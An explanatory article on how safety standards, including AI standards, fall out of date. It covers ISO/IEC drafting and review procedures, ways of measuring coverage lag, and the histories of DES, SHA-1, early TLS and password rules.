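# How fast AI safety standards go out of date as techniques change

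## What a safety standard is and how it is written and revised

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how to build, test or operate something so that it does not injure people or expose them to loss. Engineers have written standards for pressure vessels, aircraft software, the encryption that protects bank records and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Companies follow a standard for years after a committee finishes it, while techniques (ways of building, running or attacking a system) continue to change. A cipher that was secure when the committee met may since have been broken, and a standard for testing AI models may predate the kind of model that everyone now uses. How soon a standard goes out of date depends partly on the technology and partly on the process for producing standards, which is deliberately slow.

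In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. People who work on AI safety use the word more loosely, for any published requirements or guidance that governments or customers expect many organisations to follow, whether or not an international committee voted on the text.

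### Who writes standards, and what gives them force

The best-known international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They share a joint committee for information technology, which also handles AI. According to ISO's glossary, its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. Companies send experts through these national bodies to the working groups that write the text, but companies do not vote.

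Europe has a similar pair of organizations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are also national bodies. Members have to withdraw national standards that conflict with a European Standard, according to *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, writes standards and guidance and publishes the drafts for comment. Industry groups also write standards, including the engineers' association IEEE and the council that the payment card companies set up. Procedures differ, but AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds the same six broad stages at ISO, BSI, IEEE and the UN's telecommunications agency, so the ISO procedure is a fair guide to the others.

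None of the international bodies can force anyone to follow their standards. According to ISO/IEC's drafting rules, a document imposes no obligation by itself, but a law or contract that refers to it can. US federal agencies, for example, are legally required to follow NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards. In the European Union, a law states general safety requirements, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is then legally presumed to comply. A company may comply in another way, but it must then prove that it meets the requirements. Such a document is called a harmonised standard, and its Annex ZA, according to Standard Norge, refers to the directive or regulation behind it. The EU's AI Act relies on this mechanism, and its standards have been late.

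Contracts can also make a standard binding, without legislation. Shops that take payment cards follow the card industry's security standard because their agreements with banks require it. In certification, an outside auditor checks a company against a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers managing information security, and issues a certificate. The standard is voluntary, but once enough customers ask for the certificate, companies need it to do business.

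When one ISO or IEC standard cites a dated edition of another, only that edition applies, while an undated citation refers to the latest edition. A regulation that cites a dated edition can keep that edition in force long after the committee has replaced it.

### Binding clauses and guidance

Only some sentences in a standard are binding, even when the standard has legal force. ISO/IEC reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permissions and "can" for possibilities. A requirement must be objectively verifiable, and a company that departs from one cannot claim to conform. Drafters call the scope and these provisions the normative part of the document. Introductions, notes and many annexes are informative, meaning they are there to help the reader.

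Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standards, warn that judges and contract partners may conclude that a company knew of even the non-binding content in a standard and had to follow it. They advise committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and to consider dropping it if not.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC changed the procedure in 2026, replacing several overlapping rulebooks with a single edition of their Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), which came into force on 5 October. The stages below come from that edition. "P-members" are the national bodies that take an active part in a given committee.

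| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores an idea or an immature technology | 24 months | A formal proposal |
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of P-members voting; normally four or five of them must also supply experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit | Consensus in the group |
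| Committee (the chair may omit it) | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus of P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two conditions |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks | |

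At the default lengths, the rounds of voting and comment add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting time. A draft that passes the enquiry vote without needing technical changes can skip the approval vote. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If only P-members vote at enquiry, a draft needs three-quarters support to pass, not just two-thirds, because it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

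Each project also has an overall deadline. If it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, it is cancelled automatically, unless the committee has obtained a single extension of up to 12 months. The project must also reach the enquiry stage no later than six months before the limit.

Older guides describe a choice of tracks instead of a single limit. From September 2003, ISO offered an accelerated track of two years, a default track of three, and a four-year track for complex projects. Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2024), projects had 18, 24 or 36 months to reach publication, with one possible extension of nine months. All of these tracks are now gone. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, a circular from ISO's director of standardization policy, presents the single limit as stricter. It is stricter than the five-year backstop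 in the 2024 rules, but looser than the slowest ISO track in those rules, which allowed up to 45 months to publication. The new limit covers only the time to the approval stage, so a project can take 48 months to reach approval and up to 24 weeks more to be published, or about four and a half years. With a full preliminary stage and the proposal vote, the total is close to seven years.

Committees do use the time they are allowed. ISO/TC 154, the ISO committee on data and documents in commerce, decided in September 2025 to revise a vocabulary of date and time terms. Its *Adoption of a revision of ISO 34000 with no scope expansion* (2025) schedules the committee draft for April 2027, 19 months after the decision, and publication for October 2028. The same committee had put a revision of its directory of trade data elements on a 24-month track. Within four months the project leader judged that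 too short, and *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records the move to 36 months. Neither subject is known for changing quickly. In 2003 ISO acknowledged that some committees had reintroduced projects at a later stage of the process after the projects were cancelled for missing the deadline.

ISO/IEC allow no technical changes to a standard once its final draft goes out for an approval vote, and they hold comments until the next review. Distribution, voting and printing can take 24 weeks, so a standard may be nearly six months behind new techniques on the day it is published.

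### Review and repair

Under the 2024 rules, an International Standard underwent systematic review, a 20-week consultation of national bodies, at least every five years. From May 2027, committees will instead use a "stability date", the year until which they expect a document to stay unchanged. Before that date, they must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. A first edition gets at most five years. Each confirmation can add up to 12 more, and ISO/IEC set no limit on the number of confirmations.

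The new rules allow much longer gaps between reviews. A standard published in 2027 and confirmed in 2032 might not face another scheduled review until 2044, whereas the old rules would have required reviews in 2037 and 2042. Committees are supposed to set the date according to how mature the subject is, and they can start a revision at any time. A committee on AI would presumably choose a much shorter interval, but the rules don't require it to. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a briefing by one of Japan's representatives on the team that maintains the rules (濱岡, 2026), also notes that ISO starts no new systematic reviews after 5 October 2026, seven months before their replacement applies.

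ISO and IEC can quickly correct errors and ambiguities that could lead to unsafe use of a standard, but they expressly exclude information that has merely become outdated. A clarification can explain a requirement but cannot change it. An amendment can change a requirement, but it goes through the same stages as a revision. The main exception is for documents that a committee expects to change often. The committee can ask for a maintenance agency with authority to update particular parts of such a document, as with ISO's list of currency codes.

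### Faster documents

A committee that needs to publish quickly can issue a document that is less than a full standard. A Technical Specification is for a subject still under development. It skips the enquiry stage and needs a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot. ISO describes it as a document for immediate use and for collecting feedback, and a full standard may follow. A Publicly Available Specification is for an urgent market need and passes by simple majority. It lasts at most six years, after which the committee converts it into another type of document or it lapses. Both types may contain requirements.

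An ISO Technical Report needs only a simple majority for approval because it contains information, such as a survey of current practice, and no requirements or recommendations. A Technical Report on a new technique is therefore not proof that standards have caught up, since nobody can conform to it.

Committees can also adopt a text that another organisation has already written. Under the 2026 procedure, the text goes to an enquiry vote largely unchanged. This shorter process ends if the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes.

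### Four ways to write the same requirement

Suppose a committee wants to protect the data on a stolen laptop. It could write: *The laptop shall encrypt its storage with AES, using a 256-bit key.* AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001. A standard made of such clauses is called technique-naming, or prescriptive. The engineer knows what to install, and the auditor can check the setting quickly. The committee has made the technical choice for everyone, and it stands until the committee changes it.

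A standard could instead read: *The organisation shall assess the risk of losing portable devices every year, choose safeguards, and record its reasons.* This is a process-based standard, which an auditor checks by reading the records. It doesn't name a cipher, so a company could follow every step faithfully and still choose a bad one.

An outcome-based (or performance-based) standard specifies the result but not the method: *A thief shall not be able to read the data on the laptop.* This kind of standard is closest to what people want, but it is the hardest to check. As worded, the example would break the rule that requirements be verifiable, since no laboratory can test every possible thief. A usable version would specify the attacker, such as a test team with thirty days and a stated set of tools, but those details would make the standard depend partly on today's technology.

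Last, the committee could ask for an argument: *The organisation shall show, with evidence, that theft of a laptop will not expose the data on it, and an independent reviewer shall assess the case.* Engineers call this an assurance case, or a safety case. Here the company might argue that the disk is encrypted, that the thief cannot get the key from the machine, and that staff laptops lock themselves when idle, with test results to support each claim. This approach relies on the company to find the right technique and on the reviewer to notice bad reasoning.

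ISO/IEC say that requirements should describe performance "whenever possible", because that leaves the most room for technical development. In their example of a table, a design requirement would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would state the load the table has to bear. They also say that standards should usually leave out requirements about the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the finished product instead, with exceptions such as pressure vessels. They acknowledge that specifying performance can lead to long, complicated and expensive testing.

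Real standards mix these styles. When drafters cannot work out the performance they need, ISO and IEC let them name a material or product, as long as they also say that anything proved equally suitable is acceptable. A laptop standard could state the outcome in its main text, list accepted ciphers in an annex and require a yearly risk assessment to decide which machines it covers. Calling a whole document "outcome-based" is a judgement about which clauses matter most.

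### Why the delay is built in

Much of the time it takes to write a standard is spent reaching consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the committee has to answer every comment. If two P-members disagree with the secretariat's plan for a draft, they can force a meeting, and if the meeting doesn't settle the matter, another draft is circulated. ISO and IEC defend the time this takes as necessary to produce standards that people will accept and use. A standard is also supposed to rest on the consolidated results of science and experience, so someone must have used a technique for a while before a committee can standardise it.

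Users want the text of a standard to stay the same for a while. A manufacturer that has redesigned a product, retrained its staff and paid for certification does not want a new edition soon afterwards, and stability dates exist to assure it that there won't be one. Under the rules, if a project looks likely to finish after the market has settled on another solution, the committee must cancel it or turn it into a different kind of document.

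## What it means for a standard to be out of date, and how to measure it

A standard goes out of date when something it depends on changes, not simply with age. A standard for screw threads can stay correct for decades, because a new bolt still has to fit an old nut. The change can leave the standard with a gap, obsolete content or a false assumption.

The version of the stolen-laptop standard that names a cipher can go out of date in two ways. If half the staff work on phones some years later, and the standard doesn't cover phones, it has an omission, because it contains nothing specific about a technique in wide use. If researchers have also broken the cipher by then, the standard has obsolete content, because it requires or permits a superseded technique. Requiring such a technique is worse than permitting it, because a company that knows better still has to use it to claim that it conforms.

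A false assumption is harder to spot. The standard's writers took it for granted that the data would be on the disk. If laptops now stay logged in to an online store, a thief with an unlocked machine can read everything without breaking the cipher. Every clause is still technically sound, and nobody wrote the assumption down, so a reviewer who checks each clause may find nothing wrong. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a real example. Classical safety assessment relies on repeatable tests that an assessor can eventually exhaust. A robot in a busy street meets situations that nobody can list in advance, so its developers increasingly have to rely on statistical evidence instead.

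A document can also go out of date in parts. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* uses the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 separate recommendations. If most of them are wrong, the committee clearly has to redo the document. If fewer are wrong, there is no obvious cut-off, and one dangerous recommendation might be enough to justify redoing it.

### Lasting wording and lasting protection

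How long a standard's wording lasts is a separate question from how long following it protects people. A clause requiring "state-of-the-art encryption" could stay in print for fifty years without specifying what an engineer should install. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, writers of AI standards must either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or stay abstract and give users and auditors little guidance. This oversimplifies a little, since a committee can keep its main text general and revise a technical annex more often. But the tradeoff explains why long-lived wording is weak evidence of a good standard.

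Frequent revision is weak evidence that a standard is bad. If a committee changes its list of ciphers every two years, each time before anyone breaks the old ones, the standard keeps protecting its users even though its text changes often.

To find out how well a standard protects an organisation, someone has to work out what could still go wrong if the organisation followed every clause. For *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Halliday and colleagues, 2020), six researchers audited three American digital-security standards line by line, looking for security problems that would remain under perfect compliance. Such audits are slow, and most measures of whether standards are current instead record activity, such as revisions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, includes a criterion for having published, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024. A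 country could meet this criterion by reissuing an old standard with a new date and without correcting its mistakes.

Slow revision doesn't prove that protection has lapsed, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares τ_AI, the typical interval between important capability changes reaching deployment, with τ_response, the time needed to assess such changes and respond adequately. When

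τ_AI < τ_response

the changes come faster than the responses. Existing restrictions may still cover the new behaviour, though, and developers can hold back a release until better controls are ready. A hospital rule that nobody may export patient records without a doctor's approval, for example, can cover an AI agent as well as a clerk. The size of each change and the existing safety margin matter too.

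*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that a standard also set out how organisations should decide what to do about threats that no clause covers. This could reduce the harm from an omission, but it leaves the hard technical judgement to the organisation.

### Coverage lag

Omissions have a delay that can be measured. Coverage is the point at which a published standard first contains something specific and usable about a technique, and coverage lag is the time from wide adoption to that point. It has two parts:

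coverage lag = recognition time + drafting time

Recognition time runs from wide adoption until a standards body approves a project to deal with the technique. Drafting time runs from that approval to publication. Companies can often keep using the old edition for a while afterwards, so the new text takes full effect only after

recognition time + drafting time + transition period

Suppose a technique is in wide use by 2018. A committee approves a project to revise the standard in 2021, publishes the new edition in 2024 and accepts the old one until 2026. The coverage lag is six years, and a company can claim to conform without dealing with the technique for eight years.

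Recognition time and drafting time have different causes. ISO's project deadline limits drafting time, but it doesn't affect recognition time, which is how long a committee takes to notice that it needs a project. Recognition time can be negative if the committee starts before the technique is popular.

Drafting can be very quick in an organisation set up for it. NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines, kept 26 guidelines on COVID-19 under continuous review. Its staff searched for new evidence every week, tracked relevant trials and could call on a standing panel of experts. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) found that updates came out an average of 29 days after the decision to make them. NICE could change one recommendation without reopening the whole document, and it didn't need the agreement of dozens of national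 bodies.

### Choosing the dates

Measuring the lag requires a start date and an end date, and people can reasonably disagree about both. A workable date for a technique's adoption is the first year in which dated evidence, such as a survey or a count of users, shows that many organisations beyond its inventors use it routinely. For an attack, the lag starts when someone first publicly demonstrates it against a system in real use, because a single competent criminal can do the damage.

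The coverage date is the publication date of the first final document with a requirement or recommendation that a reader could act on. That document can be an amendment but not a draft, because the committee may still change a draft. Passing mentions and ISO Technical Reports don't count either.

A hypothetical example shows how much the measured delay depends on the rule used to measure it. Researchers publish a technique in 2012, the first product appears in 2015, and by 2019 surveys find it in wide use. A committee circulates a draft in 2021, issues a Technical Report in 2022 and publishes requirements in 2024. It accepts the old edition until 2026.

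| Lag in years, counting from | To the draft (2021) | To the Technical Report (2022) | To the requirements (2024) | To the end of the old edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (2012) | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| First product (2015) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Wide use (2019) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The rule gives five years. Using correct dates, a critic of the committee could instead arrive at 14 years, and its chair at two.

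"Wide" is also open to interpretation. *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards* (Tamura, 2018) cites research on video recorders, video discs and game consoles in which a format became the market's standard after winning only 2–3% of sales. Measuring from the point of majority use would start the count well after such a market had settled.

Amendments can add coverage of a technique to a standard before a new edition appears. *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Pohlmann and Blind, describes how the 2000 edition of the MPEG-2 video standard consolidated corrections and amendments to the 1996 edition. Dating coverage from new editions alone could therefore place it up to four years too late.

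### The average age of a standard's content

Coverage lag applies to one technique at a time, but we can also calculate how old a standard's content is on an average day. Suppose a committee freezes the technical content when drafting starts, drafting takes D years, and a new edition replaces the old one every R years.

On the day of publication the content is already D years old. It ages by one year every year, and just before the next edition appears it is D + R years old. Then the new edition comes out and the age drops back to D. A graph of the age looks like the teeth of a saw, and along each tooth the average is halfway between the lowest and highest points:

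mean age = (D + (D + R)) / 2 = D + R/2

If a standard takes three years to draft and each edition lasts five, its content is 5.5 years old on average and never less than three. With 18 months of drafting and a new edition every year, the average age is two years. Cutting a year from drafting lowers the average by a year, while cutting a year from the life of each edition lowers it by only six months. Faster drafting also doesn't require users to adopt new editions more often.

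Engineers use the same sawtooth to study how fresh the readings from a sensor are. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, give a general formula that allows for irregular updates. When the drafting time is constant, it reduces to

mean age = D + E[Y²] / (2E[Y])

where Y is the interval between editions and E[ ] stands for the average. If every interval is five years, the second term is 2.5, as before. If intervals of two and eight years alternate, they still average five, but the second term rises to 3.4. Users spend 80% of their time in the long intervals, so a committee that catches up quickly after a long silence doesn't make up for the silence.

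The assumption that content is frozen is pessimistic, because ISO committees can add material until the final ballot, about half a year before publication. If a committee kept the content current until then, the mean age in the five-year example would be 3 years instead of 5.5. Most standards presumably fall between the two.

The transition period, by contrast, can raise the mean. For a company that always switches on the last permitted day, a two-year transition would raise it by the full two years, from 5.5 to 7.5 years.

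How stale content is depends on how fast its field changes as well as on its age. Content that is 5.5 years old may have missed nothing in a slow field, but where an important technique arrives every two years, it has missed nearly three such techniques on average. The harm also need not grow steadily with age. A cipher can be safe for twenty years and useless the day after someone breaks it. Yates and colleagues allow for this with a penalty function that can rise gradually or jump.

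### What withdrawal records show

Researchers have mostly studied how long standards last using catalogues that list publication and withdrawal dates. Averaging the lifetimes of withdrawn standards leaves out those still in force, including the ones that have lasted longest. The economist Knut Blind therefore used survival analysis, a method from medicine, in *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (2007).

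Survival analysis can include standards still in force, because each is known to have lasted at least to its current age. Suppose a committee withdraws one of ten standards after three years, leaving 90%. Four more are only four years old when the records end, so they leave the calculation at that age. The committee withdraws one of the remaining five after five years, so four-fifths of that group survive. The estimated share of standards that last beyond five years, using what is called the Kaplan–Meier method, is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting two withdrawals out of ten would have given 80%.

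To compare groups, Blind and others use the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard, the rate at which committees withdraw standards that have reached age t. The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard for a reference group. Each x records a feature of the standard, such as its subject, and each β measures that feature's effect on the hazard. The hazard ratio for a feature is exp(β). A ratio of 2 means that committees withdraw standards with that feature at twice the rate of reference standards of the same age, other recorded features being equal. This doesn't necessarily mean that those standards last half as long. The basic model assumes that the ratio is the same at every age.

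Blind found that faster technological change shortens the lives of telecommunications and IT standards, and advised standards bodies to adapt how they maintain standards to the technology.

Tamura covered a much wider range of subjects, with 14,148 Japanese Industrial Standards from before 2009 and records up to 2014. Japan had withdrawn 4,508 of them. The mean time in force was about 30 years, counting only the years so far for those still in force, even though the law requires a review every five years. The hazard ratios differ a lot between subjects:

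| Subject | Hazard ratio (civil engineering = 1) |
|---|---|
| Automotive engineering | 0.44 |
| Iron and steel | 0.50 |
| Electronic and electrical engineering | 1.16 |
| AI-related | 1.72 |
| Information processing | 1.85 |
| Management systems | 2.13 |

The AI figure is based on 105 standards that Tamura identified as "AI-related" by their titles, most of which cover image processing and databases. They include JIS X 0208, a code set for Japanese characters, and JIS X 3005, which covers the database language SQL. Given the standard error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6, so the group can't be distinguished from information processing in general. The figure is reasonable evidence that computing standards turn over faster than building standards, but it provides almost no evidence about today's AI models.

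Citation in law has the largest effect in the study. Standards that Japanese laws cite have a hazard ratio of 0.027 compared with those that no law cites, which means their withdrawal rate is about 37 times lower. Their technology is unlikely to age 37 times more slowly. Tamura attributes the difference to law's need for continuity, which means that changes to a standard that might affect legislation should be kept to a minimum. Laws often cite safety standards, so these may survive simply because they are hard to change.

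Withdrawal records also don't show what standards leave out. Automotive standards look very durable in the table, but Tamura notes that they cover mechanical parts and not self-driving. A brake standard can stay in force for decades while carmakers add software that no standard in the group covers. Tamura suggests that the 30-year average may support reviewing standards less often. That follows only if standards still in force usually still work, which can't be determined from withdrawal records.

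The measured rate also depends on which event counts as going out of date. Baron and colleagues studied 3,551 international information and communications technology standards published from 1988 to 2008 and followed them until 2010. Committees withdrew 1,709 of the 4,671 versions of these standards, or 37%. Usually a new version replaced the old one, as with MPEG-2, where equipment built to the new edition still worked with the old. Only 367 standards, about 10%, were withdrawn without a direct successor.

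The two measures can give opposite results for the same standards. Some standards include essential patents, which cover technology that anyone following the standard must use. Baron and colleagues found that including such patents raised the rate at which committees withdrew individual versions by more than 40%, but cut the rate at which whole standards disappeared by 60%. Patent owners have reason to keep improving the standard and to resist a replacement. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that important standards may attract both patents and frequent upgrades, which would explain part of the higher withdrawal rate.

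They also tried to measure how far each standard had fallen behind, which they called the "technology gap", by counting patent filings in its field since its last edition and giving older filings less weight. A larger gap made little difference to whether young standards were replaced, but it increasingly raised the chance of replacement as standards aged. So committees do respond to new technology, but slowly. The measure resets to zero with every new edition, so it can understate the gap, because the content of a new edition may already be several years old.

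### Asking experts whether the content still holds

Medicine has more direct evidence, because researchers have asked specialists whether the advice in clinical guidelines is still right. These guidelines are like standards in that a committee writes them at one date and doctors follow them for years.

Paul Shekelle and colleagues, in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency. They surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched the medical literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update and six a minor one. Three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't decide about the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6) and one in ten after 3.6 years. They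 recommended checking guidelines every three years.

*Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), the agency's own summary, reports that seven of the 17 guidelines still in circulation were obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on heart failure and depression. The reviewers put a guideline in that group if new evidence cast doubt on a key recommendation or showed that a key recommendation was missing. A study of withdrawal dates would have recorded no failures among the 17, because none had been withdrawn.

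Guideline researchers in Spain later sampled 113 individual recommendations from four national guidelines and searched for new studies important enough to trigger an update. They found such studies for 25 recommendations, or 22%. They estimated that 92% of recommendations were still valid after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four. At that rate, about seven recommendations in a guideline of 37 would need attention after three years, even if the document as a whole still looked sound.

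The Spanish team measured each guideline's age from the date of its evidence search, which is close to the freezing date in the D + R/2 calculation. The guidelines came out a year or two after the searches began, so on these figures roughly one recommendation in ten needed reviewing at about the time doctors first read it.

Expert judgement has its own problems. There was poor agreement between the Spanish team's clinicians and its methodologist about which studies were important enough. Most of those studies changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation, but only one recommendation was reversed, so "out of date" in this study mostly means due for reconsideration rather than dangerous. The work took 43 people 1,171 hours, which helps to explain why studies of technical standards so often use withdrawal dates instead.

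NICE's COVID-19 guidelines show how much the lifespan of recommendations can vary within a single subject. McFarlane and colleagues followed 1,182 recommendations and found that they lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 60 months for whole guidelines in an earlier NICE study. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, and those about other treatments, such as breathing support, lasted 775. These figures partly reflect editing, because the researchers also counted small wording changes and recommendations that NICE withdrew or moved elsewhere. Even so, a single review date would suit the two groups badly. In *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) warned that a scheduled date can waste effort in a field that changes slowly and come too late in one that changes fast.

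## Standards that name a technique: cryptography and passwords

Cryptography is a good test of standards that name a technique, because public records show when researchers published attacks on an algorithm and when NIST stopped trusting it. AES, the cipher named in the laptop example, replaced DES, which had been a US federal standard for 28 years when NIST withdrew it. For the last seven of those years, anyone with $250,000 could have broken DES.

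### DES and AES

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 to protect unclassified government data. DES uses a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. An attacker who tries them one by one will find the right key, on average, after trying about half of them, so DES is secure only if that search takes too long to be practical.

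People argued about this from the start. According to O'Reilly's *7.5 Breaking DES*, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in roughly a day. The Bureau replied that DES would withstand any practical attack for its expected life of 15 years, and promised to review it every five years. According to NIST's own history, *Data Encryption Standard*, critics answered that encrypted data would stay sensitive for more than five years and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used.

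The government reviewed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993, and reaffirmed it each time. By the third review, the expected 15 years had passed. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. According to EFF, the machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, it found the key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys, and an average search would have taken less than five days.

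NIST could respond fairly quickly because it had a stopgap in Triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys. The designers had known since the 1970s that this would work. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) made Triple DES the preferred cipher and restricted single DES to existing systems. The permanent replacement, AES, took longer. NIST began work on it in 1997, received 21 candidate algorithms and approved the winner in November 2001.

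In July 2004, the current standard still permitted agencies to use DES, according to NIST's *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004). NIST withdrew the standard on 19 May 2005 but let agencies keep using approved DES products until 19 May 2007, ten years after the first public break of DES.

AES also names a technique, and it has now lasted 25 years, mostly because it has a much larger safety margin than DES. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which gives 2⁷² times as many keys as DES, so the 1998 machine would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ years for an average search. Each doubling of computing power cancels one bit of key. If power per dollar doubled every 18 months, canceling the 72 extra bits would take 108 years. That calculation ignores mathematical shortcuts, which can be discovered without warning. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses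 with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack that researchers found using an AI model. It works on a deliberately weakened version of AES and doesn't affect any system in use.

### SHA-1

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and digital signature software normally signs the fingerprint. Two documents with the same fingerprint are called a collision. If an attacker can make a harmless document and a harmful one that collide, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. SHA-1, which NIST standardised in 1995, produces a 160-bit fingerprint, so finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005 cryptographers published a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer, though nobody had carried it out.

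A better family of hash functions, SHA-2, was already available. In March 2006, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to use only SHA-2 for them after 2010 (NIST, 2022). That deadline slipped, and NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 and disallowed it in 2013, with limited exceptions (Vumetric, *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030*, 2022). In February 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced the first practical collision (Vumetric, *Goodbye SHA-1*, 2022).

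The ban on SHA-1 signatures came eight years after the attack was published but four years before anyone carried it out. The companies that issue certificates vouching for websites stopped using SHA-1 only on 1 January 2017, SecurityWeek reports, less than two months before the collision.

Under a plan from NIST (2022), agencies have until 31 December 2030, 25 years after the first serious attack, to stop using SHA-1 to protect anything. The long delay is less risky because some of the remaining uses, such as checking a message with a secret key that both sides share, don't depend on collisions being hard to find. NIST withdrew SHA-1 first from the uses that the attack threatened and left it in the others, which is a reasonable way to retire a technique with many uses. But in 2022 NIST also described attacks on those other uses as increasingly severe, and it still allowed eight more years.

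### Early TLS in the payment-card standard

Browsers and payment systems protect data in transit with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), the successor to SSL. TLS 1.2 superseded versions 1.0 and 1.1 in 2008. In April 2014 NIST judged SSL and TLS 1.0 unsafe. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, listed SSL as an example of strong cryptography until its version 3.1 appeared a year later. That version set a deadline of 30 June 2016 for companies to stop relying on SSL and early TLS.

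In December 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. Its *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) announces the two-year extension but warns that no patch can adequately repair the old protocols. The reasons for the delay were commercial. Stephen Orfei, the council's general manager, said in a press release (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015) that the upgrade had proved technically simple, but that the council wanted to protect merchants, though "not at the expense of turning away business". A shop that switches off an old protocol loses customers whose browsers can't use a newer one. Merchants were also changing their card readers and replacing SHA-1 at the time.

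To limit the damage, the council required payment processors to offer TLS 1.1 or later by June 2016, new systems to use it from the start, and companies still running the old protocols to have a written migration plan. Certain card terminals could keep using the old protocols after 2018 if someone had verified that no known attack worked on those terminals. The new minimum, TLS 1.1, was already seven years out of date. By the final deadline, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2018) told companies to move to TLS 1.2.

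The card industry still finished phasing out TLS 1.0 before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the TLS specifications, forbade it. The IETF had advised against version 1.0 but did not forbid versions 1.0 and 1.1 until March 2021.

### Password rules

NIST's password advice went out of date because it was based on a wrong assumption about how people choose passwords, not because anyone broke an algorithm.

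The first edition of NIST's guideline on electronic authentication, in 2004, began with a sensible limit on an attacker's chance of guessing a password during its lifetime. The limit was one in 1,024 at the lowest security level and one in 16,384 at the next, as Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explains. This is easy to check for randomly generated passwords, because an attacker who gets g guesses at one of N equally likely passwords has a g/N chance of success. A random four-digit PIN meets the limit for the lowest level if the system allows no more than nine guesses. It can't meet the limit for the next level, because even a single guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

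People don't choose passwords at random, so NIST's guideline estimated how unpredictable their choices were. The estimate was higher for systems that required a mixture of character types, and many governments and companies based their own password policies on the guideline. But users met these requirements in predictable ways. Someone told to include three digits will often add "123" to the end of a weak password, and the people who write password-cracking software know this.

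Researchers then tested the rules on passwords that people had chosen. In 2010 a team at the University of North Carolina studied old university accounts whose owners had to change their passwords regularly. Given an earlier password, the team could work out at least 41% of the later ones within seconds, because people had made only small changes. Kelley (2012) compared several sets of composition rules, which dictate the kinds of characters a password must contain, by running guessing programs against the resulting passwords. Requiring only a long password gave excellent resistance to guessing relative to the other policies. Singer, Anderson and Farrow (2013), in *Rethinking Password Policies*, traced outdated security policies in general to unstated assumptions that no longer held.

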